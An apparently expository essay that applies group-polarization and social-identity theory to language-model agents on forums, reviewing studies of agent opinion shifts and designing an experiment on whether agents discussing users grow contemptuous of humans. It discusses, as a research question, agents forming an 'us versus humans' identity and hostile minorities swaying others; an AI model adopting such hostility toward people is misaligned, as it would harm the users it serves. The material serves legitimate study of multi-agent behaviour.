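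Each group polarized, and the gap between the two kinds of group widened. Group polarization can therefore deepen a division into camps if like-minded people talk only among themselves, although here the researchers had sorted people into the groups. If all the groups in a population lean the same way, discussion can make them all more extreme without creating a second camp.

If agents polarize as people do, a forum where most agents are friendly to humans should become friendlier through discussion. Only groups with a hostile majority should become more hostile.

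### When the average moves but nobody becomes more extreme

A group's mean can become more extreme even though no member does. Lamm and colleagues illustrate this with four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2, whose mean is 1.5. If discussion moves the fourth person to 0 and the others don't change, the mean rises to 2. The group has polarized, but the only person who moved became more moderate, and the members' average distance from zero fell from 2.5 to 2.

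Lamm and colleagues suspected that much of the polarization in the early experiments came from people in the minority moving toward the majority. When three people are on one side and one is on the other, the three usually supply more of the arguments, and the fourth may also feel pressure to agree, especially if the experimenter demands a unanimous answer. But this cannot be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, published in 1971, Myers and Bishop used only topics on which most people clearly leaned one way, and they did not ask the groups to agree. The average distance from zero still increased, which means that at least some people in the majority took stronger positions.

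A group of agents can polarize without escalating. If three mildly hostile agents persuade a friendly fourth to become neutral, the group has polarized against humans, but its harshest post may be no harsher than before. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs each agent's position before and after the discussion, as well as the group's mean.

### New arguments

Persuasive-arguments theory explains polarization by the information that group members exchange. In this theory, a person's position depends on the arguments they can call to mind. If most members lean one way, most of the arguments they raise favour that side. Each member hears some new ones and moves further in the same direction.

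Suppose there are six arguments for closing a street to cars and one against. Four neighbours each know two of the arguments for, and all four know the one against. Between them they know all six arguments for, with some overlap. If each argument counts for one point, every neighbour starts at 2 − 1 = +1. After they share everything they know, each is at 6 − 1 = +5. All four have moved further in favour by reacting sensibly to new information, without trying to please one another.

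If all four neighbours know the same two supporting arguments, they start at +1 again, but they have nothing new to tell each other and stay there however long they talk. The theory therefore predicts polarization only when members know different things. The same would apply to agents. Agents that run on the same language model probably learned much the same general arguments about humans during training, so they may have few new ones to offer each other. But their memory files contain different incidents, and a thread in which each agent describes another careless user could supply new evidence with every post.

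There is good evidence that arguments affect polarization. Lamm and colleagues report that 76% of the arguments in Myers and Bishop's second experiment favoured the side that was already more popular, and that polarization was stronger when this share was higher. The correlation is based on 84 discussions, but 14 groups each discussed six topics, so the discussions were not all independent.

*Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (1984) describes an experiment that varied the number of arguments and how persuasive they were, and both made a difference. The effect of number is a problem for versions of the theory in which people average the arguments they know. If someone knows three arguments for a proposal and one against, then learns three more for and one more against, the average stays the same. If people add up arguments instead, as in the example of the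 street, the person's position doubles from +2 to +4.

Repeating even familiar arguments can polarize people. In two studies, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard the others talk about it. People who had stated their view more often became more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments and built them into their own. Counting only new arguments would miss this effect. The finding suggests that a thread full of near-identical complaints could still polarize the people who write them.

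### Staying slightly ahead of the others

Social-comparison theory explains polarization by what members learn about each other's positions. People want others to think well of them, and on many questions they see one side as more admirable. They like to be a little further toward that side than most people. Before a discussion, they tend to underestimate how far the others lean that way. In Helen's case, a typical person would tell her to write the novel if it had at least a 4 in 10 chance of success, but guesses that most people would want 5 or 6 in 10.

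Suppose four people are each at +1 and each believes the other three are at 0, so all four think they are ahead. In the discussion they find out that everybody is at +1. If each wants to be half a point ahead of the others, all four would move to +1.5 without hearing any arguments.

If everyone notices that the others have moved too, they move to +2 and beyond by the same reasoning. This must stop eventually, for example when a stronger statement would look foolish instead of admirable. Of the three explanations, social comparison best fits the idea of agents outdoing one another in a thread. For it to apply, the agents must care how they look to the others, or at least write as if they did, and must regard hostility to humans as the admirable side.

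### The most typical member

The third explanation is self-categorization theory. John Turner, Margaret Wetherell, Michael Hogg and others developed it from social identity theory, which describes how group memberships shape people's view of themselves. People who think of themselves as members of a group try to hold its typical views. A typical view can be more extreme than the group's average, because it also has to distinguish "us" from "them". When it is, the group polarizes as members conform to it.

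The theory's measure of how typical a position is, the meta-contrast ratio, can be calculated for each member:

ratio = mean distance from the out-group ÷ mean distance from the other members of the in-group

The member with the highest ratio holds the most typical position. Suppose four in-group members are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two out-group members are at −3 and −2. The member at 2 is 5 and 4 points from the out-group members, an average of 4.5, and 2, 1 and 1 points from the other in-group members, an average of 1.33. The ratio is 4.5 ÷ 1.33 ≈ 3.38. The table shows the ratios for all four in-group members, first with this out-group and then with one at 5 and 6.

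| Member's position | Ratio with the out-group at −3 and −2 | Ratio with the out-group at 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2.63 | 3.38 |
| 2 | 3.38 | 2.63 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1.25 |

The group's mean is 1.5. With the out-group at −3 and −2, the most typical position is 2, so members who conform to it move the mean up. The member at 3 is further from the out-group but also further from the other members, so is less typical. With the out-group at 5 and 6, the most typical position is 1, and the same four people should move down. No other explanation predicts that the direction of the group's shift depends on which out-group is present.

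Many polarization experiments have no out-group. The ratio can still be calculated by using the scale positions that no member holds in place of the out-group's positions. In the example, on a scale from −3 to +3, these are −3, −2 and −1, and the most typical position is again 2.

Under this explanation, if agents see themselves as one group and humans as the out-group, agreeing with other agents could push them away from humans even if nobody offers a new argument. But an agent that sees itself and its user as one team, and careless strangers as the out-group, should move in a different direction.

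### Experiments that separate the explanations

In their simplest forms, the three explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers remove or change one part of a discussion.

| Situation | Persuasive arguments | Social comparison | Self-categorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members hear new arguments but not each other's positions | Shift | No shift | Depends on who is speaking |
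| Members learn each other's positions but hear no arguments | No shift | Shift | Shift towards the typical position |
| People hear the same discussion but believe that a rival group held it | Same shift | Little or no shift | No shift, or a shift away |
| The out-group is now on the other side | No difference | No difference | Shift in the other direction |

The first two situations gave both of the older theories some support. People shift when they hear arguments without learning the speakers' positions, and they also shift when they see only others' positions, although usually less than after a lively discussion. In 1971 Myers and two colleagues compared the two influences directly. Some participants saw the others' first answers without any discussion, some discussed the dilemmas without exchanging their answers, and a third group did both. The shift was significant in all three conditions.

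Supporters of persuasive-arguments theory could reply that seeing other people's positions makes people think of reasons for them. Thinking about an issue for a few minutes can be enough to strengthen an opinion, so the participants may have supplied the missing arguments themselves. The dispute went on through the 1970s. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron (1977) argued that social comparison gives people the motive to shift and arguments make it easier for them to do so. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, a reply to them, maintained that arguments alone are an adequate explanation.

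Daniel Isenberg (1986) combined the results of both camps in a meta-analysis. On average, the size of the shift had a correlation of about 0.75 with persuasive arguments and 0.44 with social comparison. He concluded that both contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. The correlations describe how closely the shift followed whatever the researchers varied, not how far groups moved, and some experiments may have varied the arguments more strongly than others varied the comparison.

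The balance between arguments and comparison also seems to depend on the question. Arguments matter more when a group has to establish a fact, such as whether a defendant committed the crime. Comparison matters more when the group has to make a value judgement, such as how long the sentence should be. By analogy, a thread about whether a user deleted an agent's notes should depend mainly on arguments, and a thread about what humans are worth should depend mainly on comparison.

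Neither of the older theories easily explains why it matters who is speaking. Diane Mackie and Joel Cooper (1984) had students listen to a recorded discussion. The students shifted their attitudes towards the recorded position when they believed the speakers belonged to a group they were about to join, but much less when they believed the speakers belonged to a rival group. The arguments were the same, so their content cannot account for the difference. If people pay more attention to arguments from their own side, then group membership is already part of the explanation.

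Hogg, Turner and Barbara Davidson (1990) tested the prediction about out-groups with choice dilemmas like Stoner's. They expected a group to become more cautious when it faced a risk-taking out-group, to take more risk when it faced a cautious one, and to settle on its original average when it was between the two. The results broadly supported these predictions. Doise's earlier experiment on students and their school also offered some support. Opinions of the school became more extreme when the students also had to guess what students at a rival school thought of them. But the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance and disappeared when the students gave their private opinions afterwards. Lamm and colleagues also point out that the students who thought about the rival school held somewhat more extreme opinions from the start.

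### Split groups and other limits

Most of these experiments used groups whose members were largely on one side. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 students in which each group had two subgroups with opposing views. Social comparison seemed to imply that discussion would move the subgroups further apart, since each would want to stand out on its own side. Persuasive-arguments theory implied that they would move closer together, because each would hear the other side's arguments, most of them new.

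The subgroups moved much closer together. The usual polarization also occurred, but it was small by comparison. Both can happen at once. Suppose one subgroup starts at +3 and the other at −1, and they move to +2 and +1. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 1, while the overall mean rises from +1 to +1.5, further in the direction the whole group already leaned. The subgroups also moved less on popular topics, which fits persuasive-arguments theory, because people have already heard most of the arguments on those topics.

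If agents respond as these students did, a hostile minority that talks with friendly agents should become less hostile. A separate community in which nearly everyone has the same complaint is more worrying. Mixed groups may not always converge, though. Lamm and colleagues thought that two subgroups could move apart if a visible characteristic clearly distinguished them, since members might then listen only to their own side.

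Outside the standard laboratory task, the evidence is mixed. David Schkade and colleagues (2007) had small groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Agreement within the groups increased, and the Boulder groups generally moved left while the Colorado Springs groups moved right. In an experiment by Choon-Ling Sia and colleagues (2002), people who discussed an issue by computer, anonymously and without seeing one another, polarized more than people who met in person. They also produced more new arguments and tried harder to outdo each other. But Jacqueline Taylor and John MacDonald (2002) studied online discussions over two weeks in a more realistic setting and found less polarization than they had expected.

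Discussion can also make people more willing to discriminate against an out-group. Laura Smith and Tom Postmes (2011) found this effect when people shared a negative view of a group such as immigrants. Emma Thomas and Craig McGarty (2009) found that discussion strengthened moral concern among people who were already concerned about an injustice. A group with a grievance may therefore become more determined to right the wrong without coming to despise anyone.

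## Tests of group polarization with language-model agents

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment for agents. Four agents start with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, so the group starts with a positive mean of 1.5. They discuss one question until they agree, and then each agent gives its own rating again. If agents polarize as people do, the mean of the new ratings should be above 1.5.

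The researchers ran 24 groups of four agents, eight groups on each of three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B), and varied the wording of the prompts. All agents in a group ran on the same model. The group mean moved by −0.09 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.56 between groups. This gives a standard error of 0.56 ÷ √24 ≈ 0.11 and a 95% interval from about −0.33 to +0.15. The human experiments in the previous section that used the same scale found shifts between 0.26 and 0.48, all above this interval. The interval may be somewhat too narrow because groups that share a model are not fully independent.

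The size of the average shift depends on the prompts, and with one wording of the agents' profiles it was −0.44. While setting up the experiment, Liu and colleagues tried two narrower sets of starting ratings, with twelve runs for each set. None of the three sets produced polarization. In those early runs, groups that started at 0, 1, 2 and 3 moved 0.58 points toward the center.

The discussions were very short, averaging 2.5 speaking turns per run, so in a typical group of four at least one agent never spoke. People in Moscovici and Zavalloni's groups presumably said much more, and perhaps agents would polarize too if they talked for longer. Liu and colleagues have some evidence on this from repeating the runs with one of five sentences added to every agent's profile. The table paraphrases the sentences.

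| Sentence added to the profile | Expected effect on the shift | Measured effect | Speaking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.5 |
| You would rather say what you think than end up in the middle | Increase | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| You agree more easily with arguments that are new to you | Increase | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| You care about this question | Increase | −0.08 | 3.8 |
| This is a question of fact | Increase | −0.03 | 2.8 |
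| You don't want to be the one who holds up the group | Decrease | −0.23 | 2.3 |

Telling agents to speak their minds made them talk two and a half times as much, but their opinions hardly changed. Of the sentences tested, only the last, which pressures agents to conform, had an effect whose 90% interval excludes zero, the researchers' criterion for an established effect.

This is weak evidence that conformity matters more than arguments. The sentence about new arguments had almost as large an effect and narrowly missed the criterion. Judging by the spread that Liu and colleagues report, the interval for that effect runs from about −0.02 to 0.40, compared with 0.03 to 0.43 for conformity. With five sentences, the chance that at least one would meet the criterion even if none had any effect is roughly one in five.

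### Why the result looks like compromise

If each of the four agents moves halfway toward the group's mean, they end up at 0.75, 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25. The mean is still 1.5, but the most extreme agent has dropped from 3 to 2.25. The mean stays the same whenever all the agents move toward it by the same fraction of their distance. For a group to polarize, the members below the mean must move up by more than those above it move down, or some members must move further out.

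Liu and colleagues' records roughly fit this pattern. In 21 of the 24 groups, the final mean was between 1 and 2. Of the individual final ratings, 69% were in that range, up from half at the start, when two of the four agents in each group were at 1 and 2. Some agents therefore moved into the range, but nearly a third of the final ratings were still outside it.

The instruction to reach agreement encourages compromise, but it doesn't by itself explain the difference between agents and people. Moscovici and Zavalloni's students also had to agree, and they settled on positions more extreme than their initial average.

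The conformity sentence brought the average shift down to about −0.32. If agents under pressure had simply averaged their ratings more completely, the mean would not have changed. Agents with high ratings seem to have changed them more than agents near zero did, perhaps because a neutral position is easier to agree on. If hostile agents behaved the same way, wanting to get along with the others would make a thread about humans milder.

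### A polarization index without a direction

Other researchers do report polarization among agents, but some of them measure something other than group polarization. In *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2025) simulated a discussion on an online bulletin board. Each agent had a persona with a fixed initial stance on a controversial topic, such as strict environmental policies. The agents took turns posting for five rounds, and every agent saw every post. Lin and colleagues ran each setting 25 times and scored the agents' stances from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support).

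Their polarization index is the average distance of the stances from zero, ignoring the sign. They also compute a fragmentation index, which is 1 when supporters and opponents are equally numerous and 0 when only one side is left:

fragmentation = 1 − |share supporting − share opposing| ÷ (share supporting + share opposing)

Neither index shows whether a group moved in the direction it already leaned. The table illustrates this with four imaginary agents that start at −1, −1, −1 and +1. Their mean is −0.5, their polarization index is 1, and their fragmentation index is 0.5. The third column contains the signed measure from the previous section.

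| What happens | Final stances | Group polarization (signed) | Change in polarization index | Final fragmentation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group becomes more opposed | −2, −2, −1, −1 | +1.0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| The group changes sides | +1, +1, +2, +2 | −2.0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| The group splits into camps | −2, −2, +2, +2 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 1 |
| The group becomes milder | −1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

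On each index, a group that becomes more opposed gets the same score as a group that changes sides. The split raises the polarization index the most, although the group has depolarized by the signed measure.

Lin and colleagues' results show differences between models more clearly than they show group polarization. The polarization index rose most among small and medium-sized open models, whose agents increasingly supported the proposal. It rose least among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 2.0. Agents on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, more often remained strongly opposed while others supported the proposal. The drift toward support could be group polarization, if most agents leaned that way from the start, or it could be a preference of the models themselves.

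Lin and colleagues also counted how often an agent changed its stance toward the majority's. GPT-4o did so on 19.45% of opportunities, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on only 3.13%. Agents that already agree with the majority can't move toward it, so even a very compliant group would stay well below 100%. Still, the gap between the two models suggests that results from one model may not hold for another, and all of these models are now old.

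### Two camps among a thousand agents

The best-known result of this kind comes from Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*. They ran networks of 1,000 agents, mainly on GPT-3.5. The agents discussed partisan alignment, gun control or a ban on abortion. Each agent stated its reasons, chose another agent to talk to, and tried to persuade it. Agents then updated their opinions and could drop contacts.

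At the start, 40% of the agents were neutral, and the rest were spread fairly evenly around them. By the end, the neutral share had fallen to 22.5% on partisan alignment, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, and the rest had split into left-leaning and right-leaning camps. The population as a whole had no clear initial lean for group polarization to strengthen. Piao and colleagues use the same unsigned index as Lin and colleagues, and it rises both when a population splits into camps and when group polarization strengthens an initial lean.

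The two camps seem to have depended on the agents' freedom to choose their contacts. Over the simulation, agents talked increasingly to others on their own side. When the researchers replaced these networks with random or unchanging ones, one camp came to dominate. On Chirper.ai, where agents also choose whom to follow, Hashemi and Macy found two clusters of opinion about humans, but many of those agents may have differed from the beginning.

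Something closer to group polarization may have happened inside the camps. Agents that talked to more radical agents on their own side tended to become more extreme. This fits the finding that like-minded people strengthen one another's views. But an agent that simply averaged its opinion with those around it would also move closer to a more radical neighbor.

Piao and colleagues got a contrary result in one of their smaller experiments, in which they paired agents with the same opinion and had one persuade the other of what it already believed. In people, such a conversation should strengthen the shared view, but right-leaning agents occasionally switched to the left, while left-leaning agents never switched to the right. The model apparently had a left-leaning bias, and agents did not always keep the opinions they were assigned. One agent assigned a neutral opinion, for example, declared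 strong support for the Democrats.

Piao and colleagues then made the agents check their statements against their assigned opinions and rewrite any that didn't match. The population still split into two camps, but the camps were now about equal in size. So the model's preference can explain why the left-leaning camp had been larger, but probably not why the population split.

Liu's groups and Piao's networks differ in too many ways to compare directly, but one obvious difference is their instructions. Agents that must agree have a reason to compromise, while agents that must persuade have a reason to defend a side. According to *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), Chuang and colleagues (2024) found that networks of agents drift toward consensus unless the experimenter induces confirmation bias. Similarly, Piao and colleagues got more polarization when they gave more agents an explicit tendency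 towards confirmation bias. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) reports that agents took up extreme stances in echo chambers. Agents can evidently become more extreme under some conditions, even if they don't by default.

### Agreement and the pull of peers

Several studies find that agents tend to converge. In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), pairs of agents debated 362 topics from a collection of Reddit posts in which people invited others to change their minds. Both agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. One had the persona of an evidence-driven analyst, and the other had the persona of an ethicist concerned with values. The average similarity of their final statements was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. A score of 1 would mean that the vectors representing the texts' meanings point in the same direction.

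A high similarity score does not necessarily mean that two agents agree, because statements about the same policy share much of their vocabulary and can score as similar even if one supports the policy and the other rejects it. The score also does not show where agents converge, since two that end up at the same extreme would be as similar as two that end up in the middle.

Reza also gave contrarian personas to pairs of agents running on a larger model, gpt-oss-20B. These pairs converged much less consistently, although a moderator instructed to build consensus brought them closer together. On a forum, owners write the personas and there may be no moderator, so agents may not always come to agree.

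Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, compared agents with people more directly. They used 500 recorded human chats about the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which participants choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Groups of three agents on four small or medium-sized open models worked on similar puzzles. As in the human chats, members first answered alone, then discussed the puzzle and could change their answers during the discussion.

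To see what drove these changes, Tak and colleagues predicted each member's new choice of card from that member's first and previous choices and the other members' choices. The other members' choices had more weight among agents than among people. Agents also settled on a majority answer earlier than people did.

Agent groups were worse than human groups at sharing what only one member had noticed. If one person in a human group had initially picked a card that nobody else had, that card nearly always came up in the group's answers early on. In agent groups, it often never came up. In a thread about a careless user, an agent might therefore fail to mention a relevant experience, whether it would count for or against the user.

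An agent that follows the majority on a puzzle may just be treating agreement as evidence of the correct answer, but a question about what humans deserve has no correct answer. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes earlier simulated debates in which agents also moved toward agreement. The researchers who ran those debates attributed this to an imbalance between accepting and rejecting others' proposals, not to sycophancy. If agents accept proposals more readily than they reject them, the first few posts in a thread could matter more than the group's average opinion.

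### A stubborn minority

An agent whose persona tells it to despise humans may be unwilling to compromise. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) studied how agents that never change their stance affect the others. They put 50 Llama 3.2 agents in a network where each agent read every other agent's stance and reasons. Up to ten of the agents always held the most extreme supporting position, +2. The rest started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move by at most one point in each of ten rounds.

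The table shows how far the ordinary agents moved towards support, averaged over 15 runs. They started at about 0 on average, so the largest possible shift was about 2.

| Stubborn agents among the 50 | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration policy | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
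| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

Ten stubborn agents moved the other 40 most of the way to their own position on every topic. Berjawi and colleagues compared this with a classical model in which agents average numbers instead of reading arguments, where ten stubborn agents produced a shift of only 0.47. The size of the gap partly reflects the researchers' choice to fix the weight these simpler agents gave their original opinions at one half.

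In the first row, with no stubborn agents and no initial lean, the agents still moved two thirds of a point or more toward support on three of the four topics. Berjawi and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the model. A group that began at +0.5 on vaccine mandates and ended at +1.2 might therefore look polarized when it had only drifted toward the model's usual position. An experiment can detect this by including groups that start out opposed. If they also move toward support, the cause is drift, not group polarization.

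On those three topics, the stubborn agents pushed in the same direction as the drift, which may have made the others easier to move. On AI safety regulation there was almost no drift, and ten stubborn agents still moved the others by 1.49 points. No stubborn agents in this experiment pushed against a drift, but a minority that despises humans would probably have to, because models trained to be helpful and polite presumably tend towards friendly views of humans. The network was also unusually favorable to a minority, because every agent had to read all the others in every round. On Moltbook, where the median thread has two commenters, a few stubborn agents would reach far fewer readers.

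Berjawi and colleagues also measured how closely the ordinary agents' written reasons resembled those of the stubborn ones. The resemblance grew with the number of stubborn agents and was already substantial when opinions had moved only moderately. The researchers conclude that someone who reads only the texts would overestimate how far the agents agree. If this holds for hostility, agents may pick up the vocabulary of a hostile thread without becoming equally hostile.

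The evidence for this claim is fairly weak. Opinions and textual resemblance are measured on different scales, so it is hard to say which converged more. The stubborn agents also rewrote their reasons every round and may have adopted phrases from the others. Finally, the paper uses the case with no stubborn agents as a low baseline, although resemblance to stubborn agents is undefined in that case.

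### The three explanations applied to copies of a model

Copies of one model probably have few new arguments to offer one another. If so, persuasive-arguments theory predicts that they will polarize little, and a group like those studied by Liu and colleagues should stay near its original mean. This is an inference from the theory, since Liu and colleagues did not vary how many arguments the agents shared.

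Copies of the same model may still give each other new arguments. Two copies asked for reasons may each write down three, and some will differ because the output varies. Each copy then reads arguments that were not in its context, even though it could have produced them itself. This suggests a small shift in their views rather than none. Differences in memory would make the shift larger.

Tak and colleagues' results support part of this. Groups that mixed several models improved more on average than groups of copies, but only because they started with more varied answers. Once the researchers accounted for this variety, mixing models had no further effect. Whether agents are copies may therefore matter less than whether they start with different things to say. Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this, because its sentence about new arguments made agents more receptive to them without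 supplying any.

Social comparison produces polarization only if members try to go slightly further than the others in the direction the group favors. If they try to match the others, they converge and the group's mean doesn't change. The compromise in Liu and colleagues' groups and the strong peer influence in Tak and colleagues' experiment both look like the result of agents trying to match their peers.

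Politeness training is a plausible reason. A model that has learned to be agreeable may treat agreement itself as admirable. That could change if its persona values boldness or if the agents on a forum upvote the harshest post. The closest Liu and colleagues came to testing this was instructing agents to speak their minds, but an agent can do that without trying to outdo anyone.

The null result fits both explanations, because agents should stay near the mean if they are copies with few new arguments or if they have no wish to stand out.

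The experiment is an even weaker test of self-categorization, which explains polarization as members conforming to the typical view of their group. The agents had no out-group, and nothing encouraged them to think of themselves as a "we". Even without an out-group, the meta-contrast ratio from the previous section makes 2 the most typical position for ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the mean should have risen by up to half a point. It didn't rise, but that counts against the theory only if the agents saw themselves as a group.

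*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically what group membership could add. Each simulated agent has opinions on a set of issues and some degree of trust in every other agent. Its opinions move toward those of agents it trusts and away from those of agents it distrusts. Trust rises when agents agree and falls when they disagree. These rules are enough to split a population into two camps unrelated to group membership.

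The researchers then gave every agent an arbitrary label, A or B. Some agents were biased to overestimate their agreement with agents who shared their label and underestimate it with those who didn't. When enough agents had a strong enough bias, opinions and trust divided along the labels, though camps can also form without any group bias. With a very strong bias, agents trusted others with their label regardless of what they believed.

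The agents in these simulations are equations, not language models. To check the equations, Caticha and colleagues gave a language model fictional evidence and then the conclusion of an analyst whose past accuracy was known. The model's opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements. This makes the rule about trust more credible, but doubting an analyst who is usually wrong is sensible, and is different from rejecting an opinion merely because a human holds it.

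### The missing experiment

No one seems to have run a version of Liu and colleagues' experiment in which agents discuss humans, with and without a human out-group. Four agents could discuss a mild complaint about a user who deleted an agent's notes without asking. Beforehand, each would rate the statement that users are careless with agents' notes from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), with assigned starting points of 0, 1, 2 and 3. In one condition, no other group would be mentioned. In the other, the agents would learn that a group of human users was discussing the same case and mostly rejected the statement, with ratings of −3 and −2.

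With these numbers, the meta-contrast ratio again makes 2 the most typical position for the agents. If they saw themselves as a group opposed to the humans, their mean should rise from 1.5 toward 2. The other two explanations predict no difference between the conditions, as long as the agents learn only the humans' ratings and hear no new arguments from them. (In practice, the ratings might still bring some arguments to mind.)

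Reading about critical humans could change an agent's rating even without a discussion. To rule this out, some agents would have to rate the statement twice without talking to anyone. The design then has four conditions, here with invented results:

| | No other group | Human group |
|---|---|---|
| Agents rate twice without discussion | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Agents discuss between the ratings | −0.1 | +0.4 |

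With the human group present, discussion adds 0.2 points (0.4 − 0.2). Without it, discussion subtracts 0.1 points (−0.1 − 0.0). The human group therefore raises the effect of discussion by 0.3 points (0.2 − (−0.1)). The +0.4 alone would overstate the effect, because part of it comes from simply reading about the humans.

A higher rating would still only mean a stronger grievance, so contempt needs a separate measure, such as the scale from 0 to 3 in the invented thread at the beginning. A judge that doesn't know the condition should rate every post, and humans should check a sample of the labels. Each agent should also write a private statement after the discussion, in case the agents adopt a hostile tone in their posts but drop it when they answer alone. If the ratings rose while contempt stayed at zero, the agents would have polarized over a grievance without turning against humans in general.

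Adding a condition in which the rival group consists of other agents would also help. If agents become equally contemptuous of any rival, they are reacting to rivalry, and it matters little that the rivals are human. Models are trained on text about group conflict experiments, so they may recognize the situation and act out the result they expect the researchers to find. A rival group of agents would prompt the same acting, which makes the comparison between the two conditions fairer.

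The groups would have to be more varied than those in the existing studies. Some should begin on the opposite side, at 0, −1, −2 and −3, to reveal any drift in the model. Some should mix models or give each agent a different incident in its memory, so that members have something new to tell one another. Every agent should have to speak more than once, which was not possible in the groups with 2.5 turns.

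None of this requires a huge number of runs. Differences between paired runs in Liu and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.6. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points between two conditions takes about

7.84 × (0.6 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 31

pairs of groups. Liu and colleagues had 24 pairs across three models, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size within any one model. The missing experiment would need at least 31 pairs for each model it wants to draw conclusions about, and more for the comparison of all four conditions, which adds up the noise from each of them. If contempt is rare, detecting a change in it could take many more.

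## Group identity in people: preferring one's own and despising others

If agents come to see themselves as one group and humans as another, self-categorization theory predicts that discussion will push their opinions away from those of humans. They won't necessarily despise humans. In people, favouring one's own group often doesn't involve disliking other groups, but several conditions can turn the preference into hostility.

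### Self-regard and comparison

Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed social identity theory at the University of Bristol. Tajfel, a Polish Jew, had survived the Second World War as a prisoner of war in Germany. He recalled that hardly anyone he had known in 1939 was alive when he came back in May 1945, according to *Ins and Outs*, a review of his biography in the Dublin Review of Books. He hoped the theory might explain what had happened to those who died.

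Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, define social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to groups. They assume that people want to think well of themselves, and that belonging to a group can raise or lower their self-regard. How good a group looks depends on which other groups its members compare it with, so people look for comparisons in which their own group does well. They do this only if they identify with their group and the other group seems worth comparing with. A football club's supporters care about being better than the local rival, but probably not about being better than a chess club.

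Members of a group that compares badly with another have several options, most of them peaceful. They can leave. They can also choose a different comparison. In an experiment on building huts, some children who had received worse materials than the other group turned to making things around the hut. Members can also stop comparing themselves with the more successful group, or take pride in a trait that others look down on. They compete directly with the other group only if they try to reverse the ranking.

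Low status alone does not make a group hostile. Tajfel and Turner cite many older studies in which members of subordinate groups thought well of the dominant group and poorly of their own. In their view, people reject a low position mainly when it seems both unfair and open to change. If this applies to agents, those that don't question working for humans should be less hostile than those that think it is unfair and could end.

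### Groups with nothing in common

An older explanation, realistic group conflict theory, holds that groups become hostile when they compete for something both want. Tajfel looked for a situation in which groups had no such reason to favour their own members. In his first experiment, according to Age of the Sage's *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments*, 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15, in groups of eight, guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen. The researchers then told each boy privately that he tended to overestimate or underestimate, but they had divided the boys at random.

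Each boy then worked through a booklet of payment tables called matrices. Each column of a matrix listed payments for two other boys, and he had to choose one column. He knew the two boys only by code number and group. He never chose a payment for himself, and the others did not learn what he had chosen. In a second experiment, the groups were supposedly based on whether the boys preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky.

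The boys favoured members of their own group anyway. Michael Billig and Tajfel (1973) got the same result when they told participants that the groups were random, so people were not just rewarding others who resembled them.

### A choice between gaining and winning

The table shows eight of the thirteen choices in one of Tajfel's matrices.

| Points for the in-group member | Points for the out-group member | In-group lead | Total |
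|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | +6 | 8 |
| 9 | 5 | +4 | 14 |
| 11 | 9 | +2 | 20 |
| 12 | 11 | +1 | 23 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 15 | 17 | −2 | 32 |
| 17 | 21 | −4 | 38 |
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |

Someone who only wants the in-group member to do well should choose 19 points for the in-group member and 25 for the out-group member, which is also the highest combined total. A fair-minded person may choose 13 and 13. Someone who wants the in-group member to win by as much as possible should choose 7 and 1. The in-group member then gets 12 points fewer than with 19 and 25, and the out-group member gets 24 fewer, but the in-group member leads by 6 instead of trailing by 6.

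The matrix can separate these motives because helping the in-group member and beating the out-group member require opposite choices. If the two recipients swap rows, the in-group member can get 1 to 25 points and the out-group member 7 to 19. Choosing 25 and 19 then gives the in-group member both the most points and the biggest lead, so a person who chooses it might be generous towards the in-group, competitive, or both.

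Researchers compare a participant's answers to the two versions. Suppose they number the columns from 0 to 12, with 12 being the most profitable for the in-group member in both versions. A boy who chooses 25 and 19 in the swapped version scores 12. If he chooses 12 and 11 in the version shown in the table, he scores 5. The difference of 7 is the pull of winning on profit, or how far the wish to be ahead has drawn him away from the most profitable choice.

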